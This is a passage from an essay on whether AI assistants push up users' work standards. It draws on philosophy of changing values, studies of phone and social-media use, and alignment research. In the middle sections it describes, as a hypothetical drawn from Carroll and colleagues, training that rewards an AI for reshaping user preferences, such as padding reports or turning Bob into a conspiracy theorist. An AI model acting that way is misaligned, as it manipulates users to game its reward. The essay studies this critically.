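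Paul discusses choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Someone who hasn't had such an experience can't tell by imagining it how good it would be. Paul suggests asking instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

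For the January worker, this would mean asking whether they want to find out what it's like to be someone who takes great care over email. People can also learn a lot from others who have made the same change, though Paul worries that relying on their reports means choosing one's own future as if for a stranger. The people reporting have also already changed. If nine out of ten thorough emailers are glad they became thorough, that may only show that December workers usually approve of the standard they now hold.

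Longer emails are a small change compared with having a child, and the worker could try them for a month and then stop. Paul's advice fits better when a tool opens up a new occupation or way of life.

Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, a little like a group making a joint decision. In a simple version, the January worker rates a year of short replies at 6 out of 10 and a year of long ones at 4. If the standard rises, the December worker will rate the long replies at 9. If it doesn't, the December worker will still think as they did in January and rate the short ones at 6. Let *w* be the weight given to January's values, so that December's get 1 − *w*:

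short replies = 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

long replies = 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

The long replies score higher than the short ones if *w*, the weight given to January's values, is below 0.6. A worker who gives both selves equal weight should let the standard rise, because the long replies then score 6.5 and the short ones 6. A worker who gives January's values a weight of 0.8 should resist the rise, because the long replies then score only 5.

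Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires one particular set of weights. People can reasonably differ over how much they care about a future self with different values. He also lets past values count, so the December worker needn't ignore what the January worker wanted.

The ratings may not be comparable either. An enthusiast's 9 might mean no more than a 5 from someone who is harder to please. If the 9 becomes a 5, the long replies score 5 − *w* and never win. According to crazy88's article, this is the familiar problem of comparing different people's well-being, but within one person. The article considers a parliament in which versions of a person from different times vote and trade with one another. The January worker might accept long replies to clients in exchange for short ones to colleagues, and the December worker might agree. This bargain could suit both better than either extreme.

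Paul and Pettigrew both give advice to someone who has a decision to make. The email worker never had one, because the replies grew a sentence at a time. This does little harm if the January and December workers both approve of the long replies. But if they disagree, the January worker lost the chance to refuse or to strike the bargain, and has a real grievance even if the December worker is happy.

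### Four cases

The theories often agree in practice. Here is roughly how each would judge four people or households whose standards have risen:

| Theory | Cleaning more after learning about germs | A novice who now writes software | A 20-page report that nobody finishes | Answering at night because colleagues do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present desires | Good | Good | Good, if the author wants length | Good, while others reply |
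| Second-order desires | Good | Probably good | Good, if the author is proud of it | Bad |
| Informed adviser | Good, if cleaning protects health | Hard to say | Bad | Good for one person alone, bad for the group |
| History of the desire | Good, since the family learned something | Probably good | Depends on how it grew | Bad, if people feel forced |
| Behavioural welfare economics | Depends on their choices | No earlier choices to compare | Set aside choices based on a mistake | Can't judge an option nobody has |

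The household that cleans more is the easiest case. The family raised its standard because of what it learned, so the complaint is wrong to blame the washing machine. Like Lonnie with his glass of milk, the family had been acting on a mistake. An informed adviser would still object to any cleaning that does nothing for the family's health. The theories also judge each person's interests separately, so if the mother does most of the scrubbing, her adviser might disagree with everyone else's.

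A novice can change in the opposite direction from Elster's fox, and start wanting something once she finds she can do it. A school librarian, for example, might always have said that programming wasn't for people like her. With an assistant, she builds a small program to track overdue books, enjoys it and starts spending her Saturdays improving it. Her old lack of interest may itself have been sour grapes, because she thought she couldn't program. If so, her earlier self wasn't neutral, and her later self is the better judge of how to spend her Saturdays. Paul would say that she couldn't have known beforehand what programming would be like for her. But her later self can also be mistaken, like the software developers who can't stop sending prompts at night. It would be reassuring if she still wanted to program after a few Saturdays off.

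The report example supports the complaint best. Suppose an analyst used to write five pages and now produces 20 with an assistant. If each page takes four minutes to check, checking the extra 15 takes an hour. The analyst wants to write long reports and is proud of them, so nothing is wrong according to a theory of desires. But the analyst also wants people to read the reports, and doesn't know that everyone stops at page five. On learning this, the analyst would probably give up the extra pages, whether before or after the reports grew, so there is no need to choose between the earlier and later self. The extra pages could still be worth an hour if, for example, an auditor needs them as a record.

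Ana answers at night because Ben does. She doesn't have a higher standard of her own, and would prefer that nobody replied. Whether she would reject night replies on reflection depends on the alternative. If only she stopped, she would lose out to Ben, so Railton's adviser, who has to consider her actual circumstances, would want her to keep replying. Bernheim and Rangel's rule has a similar limit, because she can't choose for everyone to stop. Judging only by her individual choices, we could conclude that the assistant has helped her.

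### What people choose when they plan ahead

Researchers can observe what people choose in advance, when they aren't tempted, though not what they would want on ideal reflection. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits for social media, browsers and YouTube. Each limit took effect the next day, so people had to set it before that day's scrolling began.

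Limits were optional, but 89% of the group set one. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, or about 55 cents for each hour they avoided, so on average they did want to cut back, but not very strongly.

Using an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems caused 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The limits removed less than half of the 48 minutes, perhaps because people set them too loosely. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), reports that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. A worker who sets a limit on evening email might underestimate the problem in the same way.

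Another part of the experiment shows how easily a temporary change in behaviour can alter a person's later habits. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut about 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than other participants. A worker who tries a month without an assistant may also finish with slightly different habits, and these may affect how they judge the assistant.

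Allcott and colleagues also point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot from it. Similarly, a worker might wish they spent less time polishing replies without wishing they had never had the assistant. The experiment provides only limited evidence about ordinary users, because the researchers guided participants through setting their limits and think that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

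### What people choose when they can act together

A time limit wouldn't help Ana, because she can already stop replying by herself and doesn't want to. The relevant evidence comes from people who could choose for a whole group. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked American college students how much money they would need to stop using TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and then what it would be worth to them to have all the participating students at their university stop as well. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers could affect what they were paid and whether they had to give up the app.

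| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they need to stop alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need to stop when the researchers also ask others to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to stop, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone stopped | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure TikTok is worth $55 to its users, yet on average they would pay $24 to be rid of it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, meaning that people feel they have to use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) give a formula that connects the two numbers:

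value of using it while others do = value of its existence − well-being of someone left out

For TikTok, 55 = −24 − (−79), so being the only person without the app is about $79 worse than a world where nobody has it. For Instagram, the figure is $53. The usual measure mistakenly counts avoiding that loss as a benefit of the app.

Self-selection may make the trap look bigger than it is. The 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues) reports that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who took part said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused, which is still a large minority.

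The students' answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence at their university, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The first question involved only a four-week break on one campus, which may sound like a pleasant experiment. The students also knew that this shutdown would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at their university, and for Instagram they thought this was about 45% likely. Those who thought it more likely placed an even more negative value on the apps, so doubts about the shutdown probably didn't cause the negative values.

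People don't dislike every popular app in this way. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without navigation and map apps, which are useful whether or not other people have them. An assistant that plans a garden is probably more like a map app. One that helps people answer colleagues faster could be more like Instagram, though the colleagues may also benefit from the replies.

In the 2023 paper, Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about a standard that rises on a schedule. American consumers were asked whether they would prefer Apple to release a new iPhone every year or every other year, and 91% of iPhone owners chose every other year. The question was hypothetical, but the owners seem to have preferred a slower pace for everyone, even though nobody has to buy each new model.

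Researchers could use the same method in an office by asking Ana to put a price on stopping alone and on stopping together with Ben. Her answers would show how much worse off the race makes her, as well as whether she wants it to end.

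## What should an AI assistant do about its users' rising standards?

One assistant can't end the race between Ana and Ben, but its habits affect how much work people take on. Someone who asks for a two-line reply and gets three paragraphs has to cut them, send them or ask again. Developers shape these habits when they train a model, often by rewarding it for answers that people rate highly. This training works less well if the assistant can change what people rate highly.

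### How training could push standards up

In training, a reward function scores each thing an AI does, and the developer adjusts the AI to score as high as possible. Most methods assume that a single, fixed function can represent what the user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, the scores depend on the user's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. The same piece of work can then have one score before the change and another after it, and the developer has to choose between them.

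Suppose an assistant writes three reports for an analyst. If it writes each one as asked, the analyst scores each 8 out of 10. Or it could write the first as asked, then offer to add charts and an appendix to later ones. The analyst accepts the extras for the second and third reports, and soon thinks a report looks unfinished without them. The two longer reports score 10 each by this raised standard but only 6 each by the original one, because they take longer to check and nobody needed the charts. A plain report scores 5 by the raised standard.

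| Standard used for scoring | Finish as asked | Offer extras | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's standard at the time of each report | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 8 + 10 + 10 = 28 | Extras |
| The analyst's original standard | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 8 + 6 + 6 = 20 | Finishing as asked |
| The analyst's standard at the end | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 | Extras |

Although nobody told the assistant to make the analyst more demanding, training favours doing so in two of the three rows because a more demanding analyst gives higher scores to something the assistant can easily supply.

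Carroll and colleagues use a more alarming example, in which an AI can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he scores each further exposure at +100. If the developer scores each step by Bob's views at the time, converting him produces a net gain from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead scores highest by causing the change.

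The same thing can happen with the reports. Suppose the offer of extras annoys the analyst at first, so the first report scores 5 instead of 8. Over two reports, offering extras earns 15 points and finishing as asked earns 16. Over three, offering extras earns 25 and finishing as asked earns 24. A developer could prevent this by training the assistant to consider only the next report, but that has its own problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans ahead would learn to avoid it.

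Scoring everything by the original standard can trap people in their old preferences, even though it seems safer. An analyst who starts a job with needlessly high standards might learn to relax, while the assistant keeps adding appendices because the analyst used to like them. An assistant trained on the earlier preferences of the school librarian who took up programming might never have suggested that she try it.

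Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the scores and find that each one either permits bad influence or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. Under one of their own proposals, an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every standard the user could come to hold. Whether the analyst's assistant may add the extras depends on what counts as inaction. If it means just finishing the reports, the extras fail the test, because they score 20 by the original standard and finishing alone scores 24. If it means having no assistant, the result depends on how well the analyst would do unaided. Assuming those reports would score 5 each by the original standard and 2 each by the raised one, the extras pass, with 20 against 15 by the original and 25 against 6 by the raised. Finishing as asked passes too, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

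The mathematics also can't show whether a change is good for the person, because the same analyst's scores could describe someone who learns to value a skill or someone who learns to value pages nobody reads.

This shows that training could push users' standards up, not that today's assistants do so. Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that such failures can exist. Chatbot developers have commonly trained assistants with human feedback, in which people compare finished answers. If each option in a comparison is a single answer, this training can't reward an assistant for making the user more demanding next month.

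Standards can also rise in a simpler way. Raters may prefer the fuller of two answers shown side by side, so the assistant learns to give fuller answers by default, and users get used to them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) found that a popular test with an AI judge favoured longer answers, and corrected the scores for length. A developer who trained a model to do well on the uncorrected test could easily end up with one that writes too much.

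### Do users approve of things they later regret?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, compared users' ratings of conversations with signs that those conversations had gone wrong for them. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes to believe something false, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

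Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that users had actually acted against their values appeared in about one in 5,600.

They also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Here is how the share of positive ratings compared with the average:

| Problem | Moderate or severe risk of it | Signs that it happened |
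|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments that aren't the user's own | Above average | Below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Below average |

The study doesn't quite show that people approve at first and regret it later, because the researchers didn't follow anyone from an early thumbs up to a later regret. They often recognised the last two problems by users' expressions of regret, so we would expect low ratings there. We also don't know how the same people would have rated a different answer.

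Cases involving false beliefs are a more useful comparison for work, because users kept rating these conversations highly even after the harm had apparently happened. An analyst who is proud of a 20-page report could also rate the assistant's help highly, because nobody has mentioned that readers stop at page five.

Otherwise the study offers little evidence about work standards. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, but fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, whereas a standard may rise over months. They also don't count a change in behaviour as disempowerment unless it conflicts with the facts or the person's values. The closest case is people who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, mostly to partners and relatives.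 Some said "it wasn't me". A worker might feel that way about a year of polished emails, but the study doesn't show how many do.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would make the problem worse. They took 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to select the best. A preference model predicts which answers people would prefer, and developers use it to supply the reward in training. Selecting answers this way barely changed the share that were disempowering, so training Claude with this model wouldn't have made such answers much more or less common.

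They suggest training assistants on how things turn out for users over a longer period. A developer could ask the analyst to rate the report a month later, after the analyst has learned who read it. This should work well when the user has learned a fact, but it works less well when the user's standard has risen in the meantime, since the analyst may then approve of the charts only because the assistant made them normal. Scoring by users' later views is the last row of the table of scores, and Carroll and colleagues think it gives an AI even more freedom to influence people than scoring by their views at the time.

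### What developers ask of their assistants

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage more use or reliance than is good for a person, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

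Reliance and rising standards are separate problems. An analyst can depend on Claude completely and still write five-page reports, or use it for one hour a week and write 20 pages. Another of Anthropic's instructions is more relevant to rising standards. It asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, so a person who asks for help with the flow of an essay shouldn't get back a different argument. An assistant that followed this well would add fewer unrequested appendices. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals.

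OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it rewrote around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to rising standards. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and wants its models to consider how a person might respond to better information or more time to think. For instance, the model can point out that a user might later regret an angry email. But OpenAI doesn't want a model to treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. With the analyst, the assistant would mention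 that readers tend to stop at page five, then write all 20 pages if the analyst still wants them.

Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI wants its models to check with users about new opportunities they might want. That could help the librarian discover programming, but it could also lead a model to offer charts at the end of every report. He complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Whether to offer one more improvement to a finished report is a difficult case. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

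OpenAI discussed engagement more directly in an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It said it cared more about whether people did what they came to do than about how long they stayed, and it introduced break reminders for long sessions. These reminders might help a developer who can't stop prompting, but they probably wouldn't reach the email worker, who uses the assistant for two minutes at a time all day. Users' standards can also keep rising even when OpenAI meets its goal, because people can do everything they came to do each day while setting out to do more each month.

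Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that an assistant should support a person's well-being over time as well as their present requests. They also argue that it must balance the interests of the user, the developer and society, without favouring one too much at another's expense. Society includes the people who receive the user's work. An assistant that helps someone send 40 extra emails a day may please the sender but waste an hour of other people's time.

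*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, questions whether an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all. It argues that people form preferences from their values and reasons, and that an AI should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. We already have rough norms for human assistants. A good one meets the brief, mentions a serious problem and doesn't enlarge the job without asking. An AI could follow these norms without working out whether the worker was right in January or in December. However, the people affected have to agree on the norms, and an employer and its staff may have different ideas about what a good assistant does.

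### Asking how good is good enough

An assistant that doesn't know what a report is for may write more than is needed, just to be safe. It could ask the analyst who will read the report and what those readers need to decide. The answer often determines how long the report should be, and answering may remind the analyst that only two people will read it.

Answering the assistant's questions also takes time, say 30 seconds each. If a wrong guess about a report leads to 15 extra pages and an hour of checking, asking is worthwhile when the assistant would otherwise guess wrong more than once in 120 reports. An unwanted long email wastes only about four minutes, so asking before each email is worthwhile only if the assistant would otherwise guess wrong more than once in eight. The email worker would do better to set a standard once, such as two lines by the end of the day, and change it when necessary.

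The wording of the assistant's questions also matters. Asking "Who is this for?" leaves the standard to the user, while asking "Would you like charts, a summary and an appendix?" could raise it.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants ask questions when a request leaves out something important. It used AI to write 500 such requests and grade the answers of 25 models. A model lost points if it didn't ask, or asked about something less important than the main gap. The average score was 24.2%, but four of the newest models scored between 62% and 81%. Those models date from 2025, so today's assistants may do better.

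The score for one of the better models, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell after almost any addition to the request, including a word limit. This may be a problem for office use, where requests usually come with instructions. The AI grader agreed moderately well with the average of several human graders, and better than individual humans agreed with one another.

The test covers missing information, but a request can include every fact the assistant needs and still not show what standard the user has in mind, such as a quick draft or something to publish. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested only single replies, and they note that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on a guess. They don't want developers to treat the scores as targets. An assistant that asked about everything could score well and still be exhausting to use.

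If the assistant remembered the worker's answers, it would ask fewer questions, but memory could also push standards up. If the worker accepts a slightly longer draft on a busy day, the assistant may record a preference for longer replies and start from there next time. After a year, the worker's replies could be three paragraphs long even though nobody asked for that. The assistant could avoid this by keeping the worker's stated standard separate from the drafts the worker happened to accept.

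### Stopping, and marking extras as optional

Once the work meets the standard, the assistant can stop. This matters more for agents that can keep working for hours than it did for chatbots, which stopped after each answer. If the user asked for a five-page comparison of three suppliers, the agent should deliver five pages and stop, even if it could compare 12 suppliers overnight at little extra cost. The user would have to read about the other nine suppliers or decide not to.

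The stated standard can leave out something important. A two-line email may meet the worker's limit but fail to answer the client's question. An assistant that checked only the length would stop too early, so it needs some sense of what the work is for. It should also still mention any serious problem it has found. The worker would want to know, for example, that one of the three suppliers has just gone bankrupt.

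A developer could test whether an assistant stops when its work is good enough by giving it tasks with written acceptance criteria, some of them deliberately modest. Graders would check whether the result met the criteria, then count everything the assistant had added beyond them. Some tasks would also need a hidden flaw, because otherwise the assistant that did the least work would score best.

When an assistant thinks of a useful addition, such as charts for an analyst's report, it can describe the addition in a sentence after the finished work and say that the work is complete without it. The analyst can then ignore the suggestion, and colleagues never see the charts. If the assistant puts the charts in the report, an analyst who doesn't want them has to take them out, and removing something that already looks good may feel like lowering the quality.

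But in the three-report example, an optional offer was enough to raise the analyst's standard. Someone who reads every day that the report could have included charts may come to feel that charts belong in it. It would probably help if the assistant offered an addition only when it had a specific reason, and stopped offering it once the user had declined. A trial could randomly assign users to receive finished work alone, work with optional suggestions, or work with the extras built in. After a few months, researchers would show all of them the same plain report and ask whether it was good enough.

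Another part of HumanAgencyBench gives simulated users an unusual value, such as a strong liking for palindromes, and a choice in which following it means giving up money or another conventional benefit. The assistant should help them follow it. The models averaged 42.1%. Anthropic's scored lowest, at 25.1%, though they scored highest on the benchmark as a whole. A worker who wants merely adequate emails so they can leave at four also has a value that people in many offices consider odd. The results suggest that some assistants might steer that worker towards impressing people instead, but the evidence is weak because wanting to leave at four is much more common than caring about palindromes.

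### Holding messages until morning

An assistant can help with availability by delaying incoming or outgoing messages. If the worker writes a reply at nine in the evening, the assistant can send it at eight the next morning. The worker still clears the inbox, and the colleague doesn't learn to expect evening replies. But delaying the reply doesn't give the worker a free evening.

Holding incoming messages could do that, if the worker trusts the assistant to let urgent ones through. Suppose ten messages arrive on each of 250 evenings a year, and 1% of them are urgent. That makes 25 urgent messages and 2,475 others. If the assistant lets through 24 of the 25 urgent messages and 2% of the others, the worker misses one urgent message a year and gets about one needless interruption a week.

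Whether an assistant's holding messages until morning is good enough depends on the job. A marketing assistant who misses one message might have to apologize, but for a hospital manager the consequences could be far more serious. Colleagues in other time zones may also lose a working day waiting for a simple answer. Workers should be able to see which messages the assistant held and choose which people can always get through.

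A good test would measure both needless interruptions and wrongly held messages, since an assistant could avoid all interruptions by holding everything. Researchers would also have to ask whether people stopped thinking about work, because someone who doesn't trust the assistant may check the held messages every 20 minutes and would have been better off with the ordinary inbox.

### Is this paternalistic?

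A user might reasonably object that nobody asked the assistant to look after them. If they want to spend their evening on a 20-page report, that is their decision. An assistant that refuses because it predicts they will regret it treats an adult like a child, and the prediction may be wrong.

This is a good argument against refusing, and Sharma and colleagues would probably agree, since they think an AI that replaces a person's values with its own risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. But an assistant that asks about the standard and stops when the work meets it doesn't override anyone, because the user has set the standard and can change it. An assistant that adds 15 pages unasked also makes a decision for the user, even if it looks more like generosity than interference.

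No default length is neutral. If someone asks for "a report", the assistant has to choose a length, and many users will accept whatever it chooses. A shorter default is easier to correct, because a user who wants more can ask for it, while a user who gets too much may never find out that less would have been enough. This argument doesn't apply where leaving something out is dangerous, as in a safety inspection.

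Reminders can also become nagging. A worker who hears 20 times a day that the email is already good enough may turn the assistant off, or feel judged for caring about their work. Some people love doing things thoroughly, and an assistant should help them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the assistant occasionally check in and help a user reflect on how things are going. Every few months, it could show the email worker ten replies from January and ten recent ones, with the time each set took, and ask which they would rather send. This gives the worker a choice they never had while the replies were getting longer, and the assistant doesn't have to know the right answer.

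The decision is harder when a user has asked the assistant to be strict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food because of her health, and later asks it for fast food. The worker might tell the assistant in January not to draft work emails after seven, then ask for one at nine on a December evening. Refusing would override what the worker wants now, but drafting the email would make the January instruction pointless.

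For email, a reasonable compromise seems to be for the worker to decide in January that any change to the rule takes effect the next day, as changes to the phone limits did in the study by Allcott and colleagues. A worker who needs to reply at nine can still type the email without the assistant. If the worker didn't ask for a delay in January, the assistant should mention the old instruction once and then help. Neither approach would suit every case. Someone with a gambling problem might want a much stricter restriction, and someone with a medical emergency shouldn't face one at all.

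Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general formula can settle such conflicts, but point out that people help one another acceptably without one. For example, a friend who has promised to stop you working late can usually tell whether you are staying late out of bad habit or because of a crisis.

### When the employer supplies the assistant

Much of this assumes that the user controls the assistant, but at work the employer often pays for it and decides how it behaves. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what the developer allows. An employer that builds its own assistant is the developer, so it could instruct the assistant to write every reply in three paragraphs, and the email worker might be unable to change this.

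There is nothing wrong in itself with an employer requiring an assistant to write long drafts. Employers have always set standards for the work they pay for, and an assistant that secretly wrote shorter replies would be dishonest. But the assistant can be open about where the standard comes from. If a worker asks why a draft is so long, it can say that the company requires it. It would be dishonest to say that the worker usually prefers long drafts. This matters because a worker who believes the standard is their own can't complain to anyone about it.

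Anthropic lets the businesses that use Claude restrict and adjust what it does, but doesn't let them turn it against its users. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, and shouldn't manipulate them against their own interests. By this rule, a company could require quick replies, but it shouldn't use the assistant to make employees feel guilty about going home. Many cases fall in between. A daily message reporting that most of the team has already answered its email could be useful information, pressure or both.

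The employer may also see records of how people use the assistant, which changes the ratchet effect. The clerk in the earlier example could process 30 claims a day with AI but did better by processing only 20 in the first year. If the employer can see from the assistant's logs how quickly each claim went, the second year's target will be 30 whatever the clerk does.

| Clerk's choice | Gain per day, year 1 | Gain per day, year 2 | Sum |
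|---|---|---|---|
| Process 30 in both years | $8 | −$12 | −$4 |
| Process 20, then 30 | $0 | −$12 | −$12 |

Hiding no longer helps, so the clerk processes 30 claims from the start. The employer gets more work in the first year, and the clerk is $4 worse off than if the company had never bought the assistant. An assistant can't fix this by asking how good is good enough. The clerk needs a promise about targets, or a rule that the employer may not use the logs to set them. At a minimum, the assistant should tell the clerk truthfully what it records and who can see it, as far as it knows.

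### One assistant can't change a shared norm

Even an assistant that Ana chose and paid for herself can do little about Ben. She would be worse off if she alone stopped answering at night. An assistant that cares about her interests, as OpenAI and Anthropic both intend theirs to, shouldn't push her to stop, and it should probably help her write the reply.

OpenAI also wants its models to follow relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America. This is usually sensible, because an email that ignores the office's customs can embarrass the sender. But if every assistant in a department drafts three-paragraph replies because that is the norm, the norm becomes harder to change. New employees will send three paragraphs from their first day and may never learn that two lines used to be enough.

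An AI company could change the default for everyone, for example by holding all non-urgent replies until morning unless the user chooses otherwise. This would help people who answer at night only because they overestimate how soon the sender wants a reply. It wouldn't be enough for Ana and Ben, because each would still gain by switching the default off. Many people also might not want a company on another continent deciding when their office answers email, even if it chose good hours.

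The assistants could instead help the group decide for itself. With everyone's permission, they could privately ask each team member whether they would prefer that nobody reply after seven, and report only the total. Ana and Ben would both say yes, and each would learn that the other wasn't working late by choice. The team would still need its manager to accept the rule and someone to cover emergencies. The team also has to consider the people who benefit from the replies, because a client who depends on an answer at nine could have a good reason to object.
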